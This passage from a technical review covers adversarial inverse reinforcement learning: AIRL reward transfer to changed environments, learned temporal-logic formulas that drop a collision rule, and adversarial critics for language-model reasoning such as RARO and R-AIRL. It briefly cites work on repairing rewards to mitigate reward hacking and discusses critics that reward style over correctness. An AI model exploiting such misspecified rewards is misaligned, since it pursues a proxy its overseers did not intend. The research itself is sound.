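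The first test used the random environments with 16 states and four actions in which state-only AIRL had recovered the true reward. Fu and colleagues drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward performed optimally, while the policy for the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. The state-action reward was a shaped advantage, so it favoured actions based on where they led under the old transition probabilities. Fu and colleagues computed the policies by planning rather than trial and error, so poor training can't explain the difference.

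In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left during training and on the right during the test. The third test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learned to run forwards before its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. The table gives average true returns over five runs.

| What carries over to the new environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
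|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, a new agent trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The agent trained on the state-action reward followed the old route, which the wall now blocked, so it did about as badly as GAIL's unchanged policy.

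For GAIL, Fu and colleagues transferred the policy instead of training a new agent on the discriminator, so the GAIL row doesn't test GAIL's learned objective. The score of −58.8 means only that a gait for four legs doesn't work with two.

The ant provides the best evidence that AIRL can learn something about a goal. The original ant ran sideways, while the new one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. The recordings did not include this gait, so the reward must have favoured moving forwards over copying the expert's movements.

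### The gap on the ant and the cost of ignoring actions

The disabled ant trained on the learned reward achieved a true return of 130.3, which is 41% of the 315.5 achieved with the true reward and about halfway from the failed GAIL policy's return to 315.5. Both agents trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the shortfall comes from the reward. The learned reward may have the wrong optimum, perhaps because a state-only reward can't include a penalty for effort. Or it may have roughly the right optimum but give an untrained agent too little guidance. The ant's score on the learned reward would help distinguish these explanations, but Fu and colleagues report only true returns.

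The design of the reward function probably helped too. In the maze and ant tests, Fu and colleagues made $g$, the part of AIRL's discriminator that serves as the reward, a linear function of its inputs. A linear reward can represent "moving forwards faster is better", which applies however many legs the ant has, but it has little capacity to encode a particular gait. Linearity was not enough by itself, since the state-action version also used a linear reward and failed.

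The state-only restriction can lower the return in the original environment. On Half-Cheetah it roughly halved the return. The learner got 67% of the way from a random policy (−988.4) to the expert (1,811.2), compared with 101% for the state-action version. McKinney and colleagues describe Half-Cheetah's true reward as essentially linear in the observation, the action and the next observation, so a state-only reward can't reproduce all of it. On Swimmer the restriction lowered the return only slightly, from 139.1 to 136.4. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a reward that transfers and one that can represent the whole goal.

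### Later tests of AIRL's rewards

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeated the maze and ant tests with a variant of AIRL that adds a measure of how much the agent can influence its future. New agents came close to the expert's score in all five trials. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained AIRL's learner with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. The resulting reward failed to transfer when the robot's body changed.

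Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame such failures on SAC. They tested five transfers with five random seeds each: three between mazes, one to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. The best results came from learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh experience, and then training the new agent with SAC. In all five cases, this combination came close to SAC trained on the true reward.

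When PPO also trained the new agent, the agent did well on the simplest maze transfer but clearly worse than the SAC-trained agent on the others. Both agents used rewards from the same method, so much of the gap came from how PPO trained the agent. This is also a reason for caution about the ant's result of 130.3, since another algorithm might have done better with the same reward.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on when they froze the reward. They trained new agents on six versions saved during the last million steps of reward learning, and the results stayed good. All six came from late in training, so the check doesn't cover rewards frozen while the loop is still changing quickly.

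It is less clear why SAC makes the learned reward worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point to SAC's entropy bonus, but AIRL's reward also gives an entropy bonus to a learner trained with PPO. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou point to noise from reweighting old experience to fit the current policy, but standard SAC doesn't use those weights. SAC and PPO differ in several ways, and the experiments don't isolate any of them.

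### Failures in the original environment

Two studies from 2024 found that new agents can fail even when the environment is unchanged. One of them, *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), trained a GAIL-style discriminator on the states in 100 expert trajectories and then trained new agents on the final reward. On Ant, the new agents' true return was negative. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well below the expert's level.

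*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem with AIRL. The expert was a simulated robot arm that had to complete a task while moving at a set speed or, in a second version, while keeping the size of its actions near a set value. AIRL had 60,000 expert trajectories and only had to learn the reward for the manner of moving, because the task reward was supplied. The agent trained alongside the reward learned to move in the right manner. A new agent trained on the final reward completed the same task with the same target every time, but did not move in the right manner.

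Reward shaping can't explain these failures, because it leaves the best policy unchanged in the original environment. The results also count against Zhang, Liu and colleagues' argument that a good policy guarantees a good reward where behaviour identifies the reward. In Glazer and colleagues' experiment, the loop produced a good policy, but the reward it learned could not train another good policy.

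### How a reward comes to depend on its learner

The 80/20 example shows how this can happen. Suppose an engineer stops GAIL at some point, keeps the best discriminator at that point, and trains a new agent on it. In the last column, the new agent receives an entropy bonus with a weight of 1.

| Old learner goes left | Reward for left | Reward for right | New agent, no entropy bonus | New agent, with entropy bonus |
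|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.34 | Always left | 65% left |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 | No preference | 50% left |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.10 | Always right | 39% left |

The new agent doesn't reach the expert's 80% in any row. The last row is the worst because its reward was correcting a learner that went left too often, which the new agent doesn't do. The old learner improved through a sequence of such corrections, and the final reward is only the last of them.

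AIRL removes part of this dependence by putting the learner's action probabilities into the discriminator. For equal amounts of expert and learner data, the best $f$ is

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}$$

where $\rho_E(s)$ and $\rho_\pi(s)$ are how often the expert and the learner visit state $s$. In the 80/20 example there is only one state, so the second term is zero and $f$ favours left by 1.39 whatever the learner does. With many states, the second term depends on where the learner goes. If the expert spends 1% of its time in a state and the learner spends 10%, $f$ is lower there by $\ln 10$, or 2.3. The term disappears once the learner matches the expert, but the formula still gives no value for states that neither of them visits.

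A new agent starts in states that the original learner has stopped visiting. An untrained walking robot, for example, falls over constantly. Early in the loop, the learner fell too, and the discriminator learned to give falls a low score. Later learners stopped falling, so recent batches contained no falls to keep that score low. Fu and colleagues mix in negatives from the previous 20 rounds to counter this forgetting, but those rounds may not include the first falls.

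Sapora and colleagues point out that older IRL methods had some protection against learning a reward that fails to train a new agent, because they used each reward for a full training run. GAIL and AIRL never test a reward from late in training on an untrained agent.

McKinney and colleagues tested how the amount of training the first agent receives affects new agents trained on the learned reward. The rewards were learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. On Half-Cheetah, they varied the first agent's total training between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training made the first agent better but the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward was learned from little data on how to get from bad running to good. The effect did not appear clearly in their small discrete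 environments.

They also studied an environment with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely left that room, and the learned reward sometimes had false peaks in the outer room. Some new agents went to those peaks and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks shrank the peaks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. The false peaks arose because there was too little data outside the first agent's usual states. This cause applies equally to adversarial training, although none of these rewards came from a discriminator.

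### Rewards that work for new agents

Sapora and colleagues changed the loop in three main ways. They kept every past trajectory as a negative example, averaged the scores of five discriminators trained on five different learners, and occasionally replaced a learner with an untrained one. They then measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the states that the learners visited.

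| Method | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| All past trajectories | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Occasional untrained learners | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method without untrained learners | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The results for five learners are much less noisy than those for a single learner. Restarting learners helped most, which fits the idea that the discriminator needs continued training on the behavior of inexperienced learners. The larger network didn't help, so lack of capacity was not the problem. Correlation is an imperfect measure of distance from the true reward, because shaping can lower the correlation without changing the best policy. But new agents trained on the improved rewards did significantly better, which supports using the measure here.

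Sapora and colleagues then added a shaping term to make the reward easier to learn from. They evolved this term over 300 generations of 64 candidates, judging each by how quickly new agents' scores on the learned reward rose. With it, new agents matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, so some of the remaining shortfall must have come from slow or stuck training rather than a reward with the wrong optimum. The full method also beat behavioural cloning when 5% of actions were random and when the robots' limb lengths were changed, but it needs a simulator fast enough for thousands of training runs.

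Other methods change how the reward is fitted. *BC-IRL* (2023) adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better, instead of raising the reward around the demonstrations. It achieved more than twice the success rate of earlier IRL methods in difficult tests of generalisation. McKinney and colleagues report that new agents also matched the expert when trained on rewards learned by f-IRL, a 2020 method by Ni and colleagues. f-IRL directly calculates how changing the reward would affect the difference between the states the learner visits and those the expert visits. It is designed to produce a single reward that stays valid after training.

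How long the new agent trains can also matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct faulty rewards and trained new agents on the corrected rewards. These agents were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The paper still advises training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair, because the corrected reward may not remain valid if training runs longer.

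These changes make a reward less dependent on one learner, but a reward fitted in one environment can still fail in another. When Glazer and colleagues learned a speed reward from one kind of task, new agents reached 82–93% of the target speed on that kind of task and only 20–50% on others. They found that training one shared reward on a wide variety of tasks was key to making it transfer.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this kind of failure in a simulated recommendation system by making each user's favourite genre increasingly scarce. The new conditions pushed policies into situations that were rare or absent in the original data. With two earlier methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, returns fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of visits to such situations. The paper's method, which learns from several tasks together, showed no clear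 decline. The program could compute the best policy for each reward exactly, so the losses came from the rewards.

In ordinary applications, an agent also has to learn how the new environment works. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the resulting error into mistakes in the reward, which come from the original demonstrations, and mistakes about the new environment's transitions. Its method takes the new environment into account while learning the reward, instead of fixing the reward first and planning afterwards.

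Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the first kind of error, as the theory of identifiability predicts, but they take a lot of work to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first collects demonstrations in every available environment, then chooses the ones that will most reduce uncertainty about the reward. This method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward, with a guarantee that covers transfer to any dynamics. It requires an expert who can perform the task in each chosen environment, which is much easier to arrange for a simulated robot than for a person.

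## A case where the learned objective can be read as a formula

When the discriminator is a neural network, researchers can test the learned objective only indirectly, for instance by training new agents on it. Liu and colleagues instead used a formula in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Someone who knows the task can read the formula and look for missing rules. In one of their two experiments, the formula left out a safety rule. In the other, it gained a useful rule that had not been learned from the original data.

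### How a formula scores a trajectory

The smallest parts of a formula are inequalities, such as "the distance to A's centre is below 1.5". *Eventually* requires the inequality to hold at one or more steps in a given range, and *always* requires it to hold at every step in the range. The words "and", "or" and "not" combine these parts into longer formulas.

*Robustness* measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies a formula, and is negative when the trajectory violates it. For a single inequality, it is the margin by which the inequality holds. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its range of steps, and "always" takes the smallest. "Or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.

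Suppose a robot must eventually come within 1.5 of A's centre and always stay more than 1 away from the centre of an obstacle.

| Step | Distance to A | Margin for A | Distance to obstacle | Margin for obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | −3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The visit to A has a robustness of 0.5 and the obstacle rule has 0.2, so the whole formula has 0.2. If the robot had passed 0.7 from the obstacle's centre at step 2, the formula's robustness would be −0.3, however close the robot came to A.

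A formula applies to a whole trajectory, so it can express goals that a reward for single state-action pairs cannot. For example, a gardener who waters a plant on every fifth visit satisfies the formula "always, at least one of the next five visits includes watering", while a learner that waters at random sometimes violates it.

### Refitting the formula and retraining the learner

The loop starts with the expert's trajectories and any existing negative examples. If there are no negative examples, a policy with random parameters generates the first batch. In each round, the program refits the formula, trains the learner to maximize the formula's robustness, and adds the learner's new trajectories to the negative examples.

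A specially built neural network represents the formula during training, so the program can adjust thresholds, time ranges and logical structure together. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\epsilon - l_i\,r(x_i)\big) + \beta_1 R - \beta_2\,\epsilon$$

Here $r(x_i)$ is a smooth approximation of the robustness of trajectory $x_i$, and $l_i$ is +1 for the expert's trajectories and −1 for the negatives. The formula should separate the two sets by a margin of $\epsilon$, $R$ measures the formula's complexity, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. Gradient training alone tended to get stuck, so Liu and colleagues combined it with a global search, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

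The learner's network has a memory because the right action for a robot halfway between two regions may depend on which one it has just left. The program also has the robot's equations of motion, so it can calculate how a change in the policy would change the robustness without trial-and-error reinforcement learning.

The loop stops when no formula classifies every trajectory correctly. Taken literally, this is a weak test of whether the learner matches the demonstrations, because a single learner trajectory that closely resembles a demonstration is enough to stop the loop. The loop would also stop if a correct formula existed but the search failed to find it.

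### The robot and the missing obstacle

The first experiment uses a scenario from *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, Mehdipour and Belta, 2020), which states the robot's task as a formula. In 300 demonstrations of 20 steps each, a robot visits region A or region B, then goes to region C, and always avoids an obstacle. For each step, the program received the robot's distances from the centres of the three regions and the obstacle, so the engineers had already specified which places might matter.

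Liu and colleagues ran four rounds. The table compares the formula they obtained with the one from 2020.

| Part of the task | Intended formula | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | In A or B at some step from 1 to 10 | Within 1.5 of A's centre at some step from 2 to 14, or within 0.86 of B's at some step from 4 to 12 |
| C | In C at some step from 11 to 20 | Within 0.69 of C's centre at some step from 12 to 20 |
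| Obstacle | Outside it at every step from 0 to 20 | No rule |

The learned formula describes the visits well, although the time ranges for A and C overlap, so a fast enough robot could visit C at step 12 and A at step 14. The formula omits the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the other conditions are enough to classify the data and that their method favours simple formulas.

The omission matters because a robot can satisfy the formula while hitting the obstacle. Suppose a robot passes 0.3 from B's centre at step 8, drives through the middle of the obstacle at step 12 and stops 0.2 from C's centre at step 16. The margins are 0.56 for B and 0.49 for C, so the robustness is 0.49. A second robot that detours around the obstacle and stops 0.3 from C's centre has a robustness of only 0.39, so it scores lower than the robot that collided.

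The trained policy still completed the task and avoided the obstacle, presumably because a good route under the formula happened to miss it. If someone moved the obstacle onto that route and retrained the policy with the same formula, nothing in the objective would make the robot avoid it.

The learner also tended to go to B from every starting position, although the task allowed either A or B. Liu and colleagues explain that it could not raise its robustness by choosing different regions from different starts. The thresholds support this. A trajectory through A's centre has a margin of 1.5 there, and one through B's centre has 0.86, but both must then visit C, where the margin cannot exceed 0.69. Since "and" takes the smallest value, the best possible robustness is 0.69 by either route. The controller from 2020 had the same tendency even though its designers supplied the correct formula,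 so the tendency probably comes from maximising robustness rather than from errors in the learned formula.

This is a form of mode collapse that the loop cannot detect. The formula evaluates one trajectory at a time, and a learner trajectory through B can look just like one of the expert's. GAIL's discriminator would raise the reward for going to A, but a formula that has to accept every demonstration cannot penalize the learner for never going there.

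This failure to match does not harm the intended goal, because the robot completes the task whichever region it visits. The reverse happened in Abbeel and Ng's highway example, where the learner matched the demonstrator closely but its reward assigned the wrong value to collisions.

### The car that learned a speed bound

In the second experiment, the learner controls a car heading for an unmarked pedestrian crossing in fog. Another car, driven by a sensible human, is ahead in the next lane and blocks the view. The learner has to work out from the other car's braking whether someone is crossing.

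Liu and colleagues generated 800 trajectories in Carla, a driving simulator. In the 400 positive examples, the learner's car stops when the other car stops and otherwise keeps its speed. In 200 of the negative examples, the learner's car stops even though nobody is crossing, and in the other 200 it fails to slow down for a pedestrian.

After the first round, the learner drove so fast that, when there was a pedestrian, it stopped far ahead of the other car. This was dangerous because the other car had stopped just before the crossing. None of the original negatives showed this mistake, but the loop added the learner's fast trajectories as new negatives. After three rounds, the formula accepted a trajectory if it met all the conditions in either column below.

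| Condition | Other car keeps going | Other car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Other car's speed | Above 2.35 at every step from 45 to 47 | Below 2.94 at some step from 42 to 55 |
| Learner's speed | Above 1.31 at every step from 20 to 57 | Below 0.01 at some step from 20 to 57 |
| Speed bound | Below 5.55 at every step from 24 to 46 | Below 5.55 at every step from 24 to 46 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the bound of 5.55 to the adversarial training. They print only the final formula, so the car's driving is the only evidence that the first round had no effective bound. They also don't compare the result with further training on the original negatives alone. Still, the car made a specific mistake, the loop recorded it, and the final formula contains a rule against it. This is the most direct example discussed so far of how the loop can improve an objective.

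The formula still has gaps. If the other car first brakes at step 48, that satisfies the first column's condition, and the formula accepts a learner that drives on towards the pedestrian. The second column requires the learner's car to be stationary at only one step, so it could stop briefly at step 20 and then drive over the crossing. Nothing in the original data led the loop to rule out either trajectory, and apparently nothing in the later learners' behaviour did either.

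An engineer who notices a gap can edit the formula. Liu and colleagues added a general speed limit of 10 by hand, then lowered it to 4 to represent road works and retrained the learner. The new policy obeyed the lower limit and the learned rules, although the expert had driven faster than 4 in the demonstrations. A revised version of the paper, *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes fine-tuning the policy after such an edit.

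An engineer could also enforce the missing rule outside the learned objective. Liu, Mehdipour and Belta used a filter that changes any action that would break a safety constraint. In 1,000 tests with randomly placed obstacles that were absent from the controller's training, 99.5% of the trajectories were safe and completed the task. The filter requires the obstacles' positions. Both remedies also depend on a person who already knows the rule.

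### Rules that the learner never breaks

The two experiments suggest that, in general, the loop learns a rule only if some learner breaks it while it is still missing from the formula. A short argument makes this precise for the simplest formulas. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), which uses a related logic, calls a formula *consistent* if every positive example satisfies it and every negative example violates it. A consistent formula is *minimally consistent* if no smaller formula is consistent.

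If a minimally consistent formula consists of several rules joined by "and", each rule must reject at least one negative that all the other rules accept. Deleting a rule makes the formula easier to satisfy, so it still accepts all the expert's trajectories. If it also still rejected all the negatives, it would be a smaller consistent formula, which is impossible because the original is minimal.

For the robot, this means the obstacle rule stays in the formula only if some learner visits A or B, reaches C on time and hits the obstacle on the way. A learner that hits the obstacle but never reaches C doesn't help keep the rule, because the formula already rejects its trajectory for missing C. A skilled learner that happens to avoid the obstacle doesn't help either.

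A formula can lose a rule during training. Suppose the first, random policy often hits the obstacle, and the first formula forbids this. Once later formulas require the visits to A or B and to C, those requirements may be enough to reject all the early collisions. The obstacle rule would then be redundant, and the preference for simplicity would remove it, even though every old negative is still in the data.

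The loss function in Liu and colleagues' method only approximates minimal consistency, so a redundant rule could survive if it widens the margin by pushing borderline negatives further below zero. A learner can also break a rule without the formula gaining that rule, so the converse of the general limit is unreliable too. The car stopped in the wrong place, but the final formula limits speed and doesn't mention position. This can happen because a negative example shows only that a trajectory should fail, not which rule it broke, and the program selects whichever difference from the expert fits best.

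A learner can expose missing rules if it has a reason to break them. *ILCL* (2025) sets up a game between a program that searches for a formula and a learner that maximises a known task reward while obeying the current formula. If a short route through the obstacle earned more reward, this learner would take it until the formula forbade it. In contrast, the robot that learned to visit B and C gained nothing from a collision unless the detour reduced its robustness. The *ILCL* approach requires someone to supply the task reward.

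*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) uses no negative examples. Its method selects for short formulas that permit as little behaviour as possible. Adding "always avoid the obstacle" makes a formula permit less, so such a method could keep the rule even if no learner ever broke it. But it could also turn a coincidence into a rule. If all the demonstrations happened to pass the obstacle on the left, a strict formula might forbid passing on the right.

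### The missing oracle

The loop resembles *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a method for building programs that meet a formal specification. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) treats this method as learning by repeatedly questioning an *oracle*, a source of correct answers. The synthesiser proposes a program, and the oracle either confirms that it meets the specification or returns a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. The synthesiser then proposes a program that handles all the counterexamples so far.

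*Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) describes a method that searches for a true-or-false condition. If a candidate is wrong, an oracle can return cases where the condition should hold as well as cases where it should not. For the robot, such an oracle would label the trajectory through the obstacle bad and a safe trajectory through B good, regardless of who produced them.

The adversarial loop has no oracle and labels every learner trajectory as wrong. In the driving experiment this label happened to be right, but the program would have given a safe but unusual approach the same label. Suppose every demonstration through B passes within 0.5 of its centre, while a learner that performs the task correctly passes at 0.7. The program can separate them by lowering the threshold for B to 0.6. The new formula matches the demonstrations more closely but describes the goal less accurately,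 because both robots visited the region.

False labels would do more damage if the loop continued after the learner had become indistinguishable from the expert. Suppose 150 demonstrations go through A and 150 through B, and the data also include 300 learner trajectories that look like the expert's trips through B. A formula that allows both regions misclassifies all 300 learner trajectories, while one that requires A misclassifies only the 150 demonstrations through B. A program that minimises errors would therefore require A and forbid a good route through B. The stopping rule prevents this, so it is essential even though it is a weak test of whether the learner matches the expert.

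Some methods get reliable labels from elsewhere. Xu, Saha and colleagues, in *Advisory Temporal Logic Inference and Controller Design for Semiautonomous Robots*, infer formulas from successful and failed attempts at a task, so whether an attempt counts as good doesn't depend on who made it. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) looks for formulas that separate desirable from undesirable strategies. These formulas describe the probabilities of a strategy's behavior, so they could in principle express that a robot never chooses A. In *Counter-example guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dang, Donzé and colleagues, 2024), a neural network learns to imitate a complex controller, and counterexamples guide the choice of new training data. There the engineer supplies the temporal-logic requirement in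 advance, whereas Liu and colleagues' loop is meant to learn it.

A person can act as the oracle without writing down the whole goal. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which the program asks about cases where its candidate formulas disagree. For the robot, one candidate might include the obstacle rule and another omit it. The program could then show the expert a trajectory that visits B and C but hits the obstacle, and ask whether it is acceptable. A single "no" would rule out the formula without the obstacle rule, even if no learner had ever hit the obstacle.

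## Adversarial imitation in language models

Asking an expert about individual cases works only while the expert is available. Most collections of expert writing, such as solved problems and published poems, contain only finished answers. Since 2025, several research groups have used the adversarial refinement loop to learn a reward for language models from such answers.

### From states and actions to questions and answers

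In this version of the loop, the state is a question and the action is a written answer. The expert's answers are the positive examples, and the learner's own answers to the same questions are the negatives. The discriminator is also a language model, usually called a critic or judge, and its verdict on an answer is the learner's reward. Training samples several answers to each question and makes the learner more likely to produce those with above-average rewards. *GLARE* (2026) uses this design to predict how a meeting will continue.

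Language is easier than robotics in one respect. As *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) points out, each new token is added to the text so far, so the transitions are known and deterministic. But that paper's experiments used a classifier, trained once, to pick the best of several answers instead of alternating the updates, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) explains. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats language model alignment in general as an inverse reinforcement learning problem.

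Tasks with checkable answers are especially useful for studying the loop. A researcher can hide the checking program, or verifier, during training and reward the learner only for answers that pass as the expert's. Afterwards, the researcher can use the verifier to count the correct answers. For an arithmetic problem, the intended goal is a correct answer, so this count measures fairly directly whether the learned objective led towards the goal.

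### RARO's critic

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) describe such a test in detail in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses one language model as both learner and critic. The learner reads a question, reasons in writing and gives an answer. The critic reads the question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the learner, without the reasoning behind them. It then reasons in writing and chooses the first answer, the second or a tie.

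On the mathematics tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so a tie gives it the higher expected reward when its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The learner receives 1 if the critic chooses the learner's answer and 0.6 for a tie.

A simpler critic would read one answer at a time and label it "expert" or "policy", and the learner would get a reward of 1 whenever the label is "expert". Cai and colleagues found that this design becomes unstable. As the learner approaches the expert, the critic can only guess, so the rewards become random, whereas GAIL's discriminator gives a constant reward at that point. In a group of 16 equally good answers, about eight get the higher reward by luck, and training makes those eight more likely. If the critic instead compares answers in pairs and can declare a tie, every answer in the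 group can get 0.6, and the learner doesn't change.

On problems with a single right answer, this scoring can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. A correct answer is the same as the expert's, so it should earn 0.6 from a tie, while a wrong answer that the critic labels as the expert's earns 1. If the critic never declares a tie when the answers differ, a correct answer earns more on average only if the critic mislabels wrong answers this way less than 60% of the time. In practice, lowering the learner's tie reward to 0.4 or 0.2 changed accuracy by less than two points.

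Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer of all the learner's past answers, as a remedy for cycling.

### Gains over other methods and the gap to a verifier

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the learner combines four numbers to make 24, as in 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. In the third task, the learner writes a poem from a short prompt. Published poems served as the expert answers, and GPT-5 chose the better poem in each pair. The table gives each model's size in parameters, which are its adjustable weights.

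| Task and size | Before training | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training on a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion (win rate) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | No verifier |

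RARO beat the best other method by 13.7 points on Countdown, by 8.2 on DeepMath with the largest model, and by 19.1 on poetry. It achieved 94% of the improvement that a verifier gives on Countdown, but only 55–60% on DeepMath. This gap fits the difficulty of checking answers, since checking a Countdown expression takes a line of arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. RARO also needed more training steps than training with the verifier, and each step took 15–32% longer.

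The critic can also select one of the learner's answers by comparing several in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per question, this raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. This is good evidence that the critic responds to correctness, because the learner wrote both answers in each comparison, and a critic that recognised only the expert's style would have had little basis for choosing between them.

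The poetry results are harder to interpret. GPT-5 still preferred the published poem three times out of four, and the rewards oscillated during training. Cai and colleagues warn that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages, so the final critic may not reflect a lasting standard for good poetry.

### Removing parts of RARO

Cai and colleagues also removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

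| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Ties settled at about 70% of verdicts |
| Separate models for learner and critic | 39.4% | – |
| No tie option | 38.6% | – |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% | The learner's reward became much noisier |
| No written reasoning by the critic | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Severe oscillation after about 300 steps, then only ties |

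The standard deviations are about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point difference from the tie option could be chance. The bigger losses are more convincing because training also visibly failed in those cases. Without written reasoning, the critic probably could not reach the 55% confidence that makes a choice worthwhile.

A tie rate of 70% is surprisingly high for a learner with a final accuracy of 41%. Many of those ties probably involved a wrong answer, which earned the same 0.6 as a right one. This may partly explain why a verifier did better.

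The critic's instructions are a more serious complication because, in the mathematics tasks, they tell the model to act as an expert critic and determine which answer is correct. The training reward depends only on finding the expert's answer, but the instructions already direct the model towards correctness, and its earlier training included plenty of mathematics. None of the ablations uses a prompt that asks only who wrote each answer. RARO therefore shows that the loop can strengthen a critic that starts with some idea of correctness, but it is weaker evidence that a critic would learn to judge correctness from the expert's answers alone.

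### Rewards for individual reasoning steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the loop to the reasoning as well as the answer. Its method, R-AIRL, requires demonstrations that include the expert's written reasoning. For each token it scores, the critic estimates the probability $D$ that the token belongs to good reasoning, and the reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The critic can score every token, every 15th token or only the last one.

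To stabilise training, Fanconi and colleagues keep the 50 most recent batches in a replay buffer, update the critic three times for each update of the learner, and cap the token rewards. The cap seems to matter least. In one test, accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% for every cap they tried and was 58% with no cap.

A model with 7 billion parameters reached 85.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the critic scored only the last token, but only 38.4% when the critic scored every token. Supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behavioural cloning, reached 70.1%, and training on a verifier reached 89.0%. The best of three versions of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and data set, although choosing the best version favours R-AIRL slightly. In some runs the learned reward rose, or the critic's accuracy fell towards 50%, without a lasting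 gain in correct answers, so a learner can seem to have matched the expert when its reasoning has not improved.

Fanconi and colleagues also measured whether the reward followed correctness or style. They had expected a critic trained on plain expert and learner labels to pick up style, so R-AIRL instead labels the learner's reasoning positive if it ends in the expert's answer and negative if it doesn't. The negatives also include copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus.

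With plain labels, a smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31%, and the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18. Labelling by agreement with the expert's answer raised accuracy to 56% and the correlation to 0.47. The deliberate errors raised the correlation to 0.54 and left accuracy about the same. The reward's correlation with the format of the text fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

This is direct evidence that a plain critic can reward the wrong thing. It also means R-AIRL's good results are only weak evidence about the plain loop. In school mathematics, the expert's final answer is normally right, so comparing answers with it achieves most of what a verifier would.

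To test R-AIRL's critic, Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct reasoning and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best model, the drop fell within seven tokens of the error 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The critic had trained on very similar deliberate errors, so this result is less surprising and does not show that the critic would detect other kinds of mistake.

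### Length and style in chat answers

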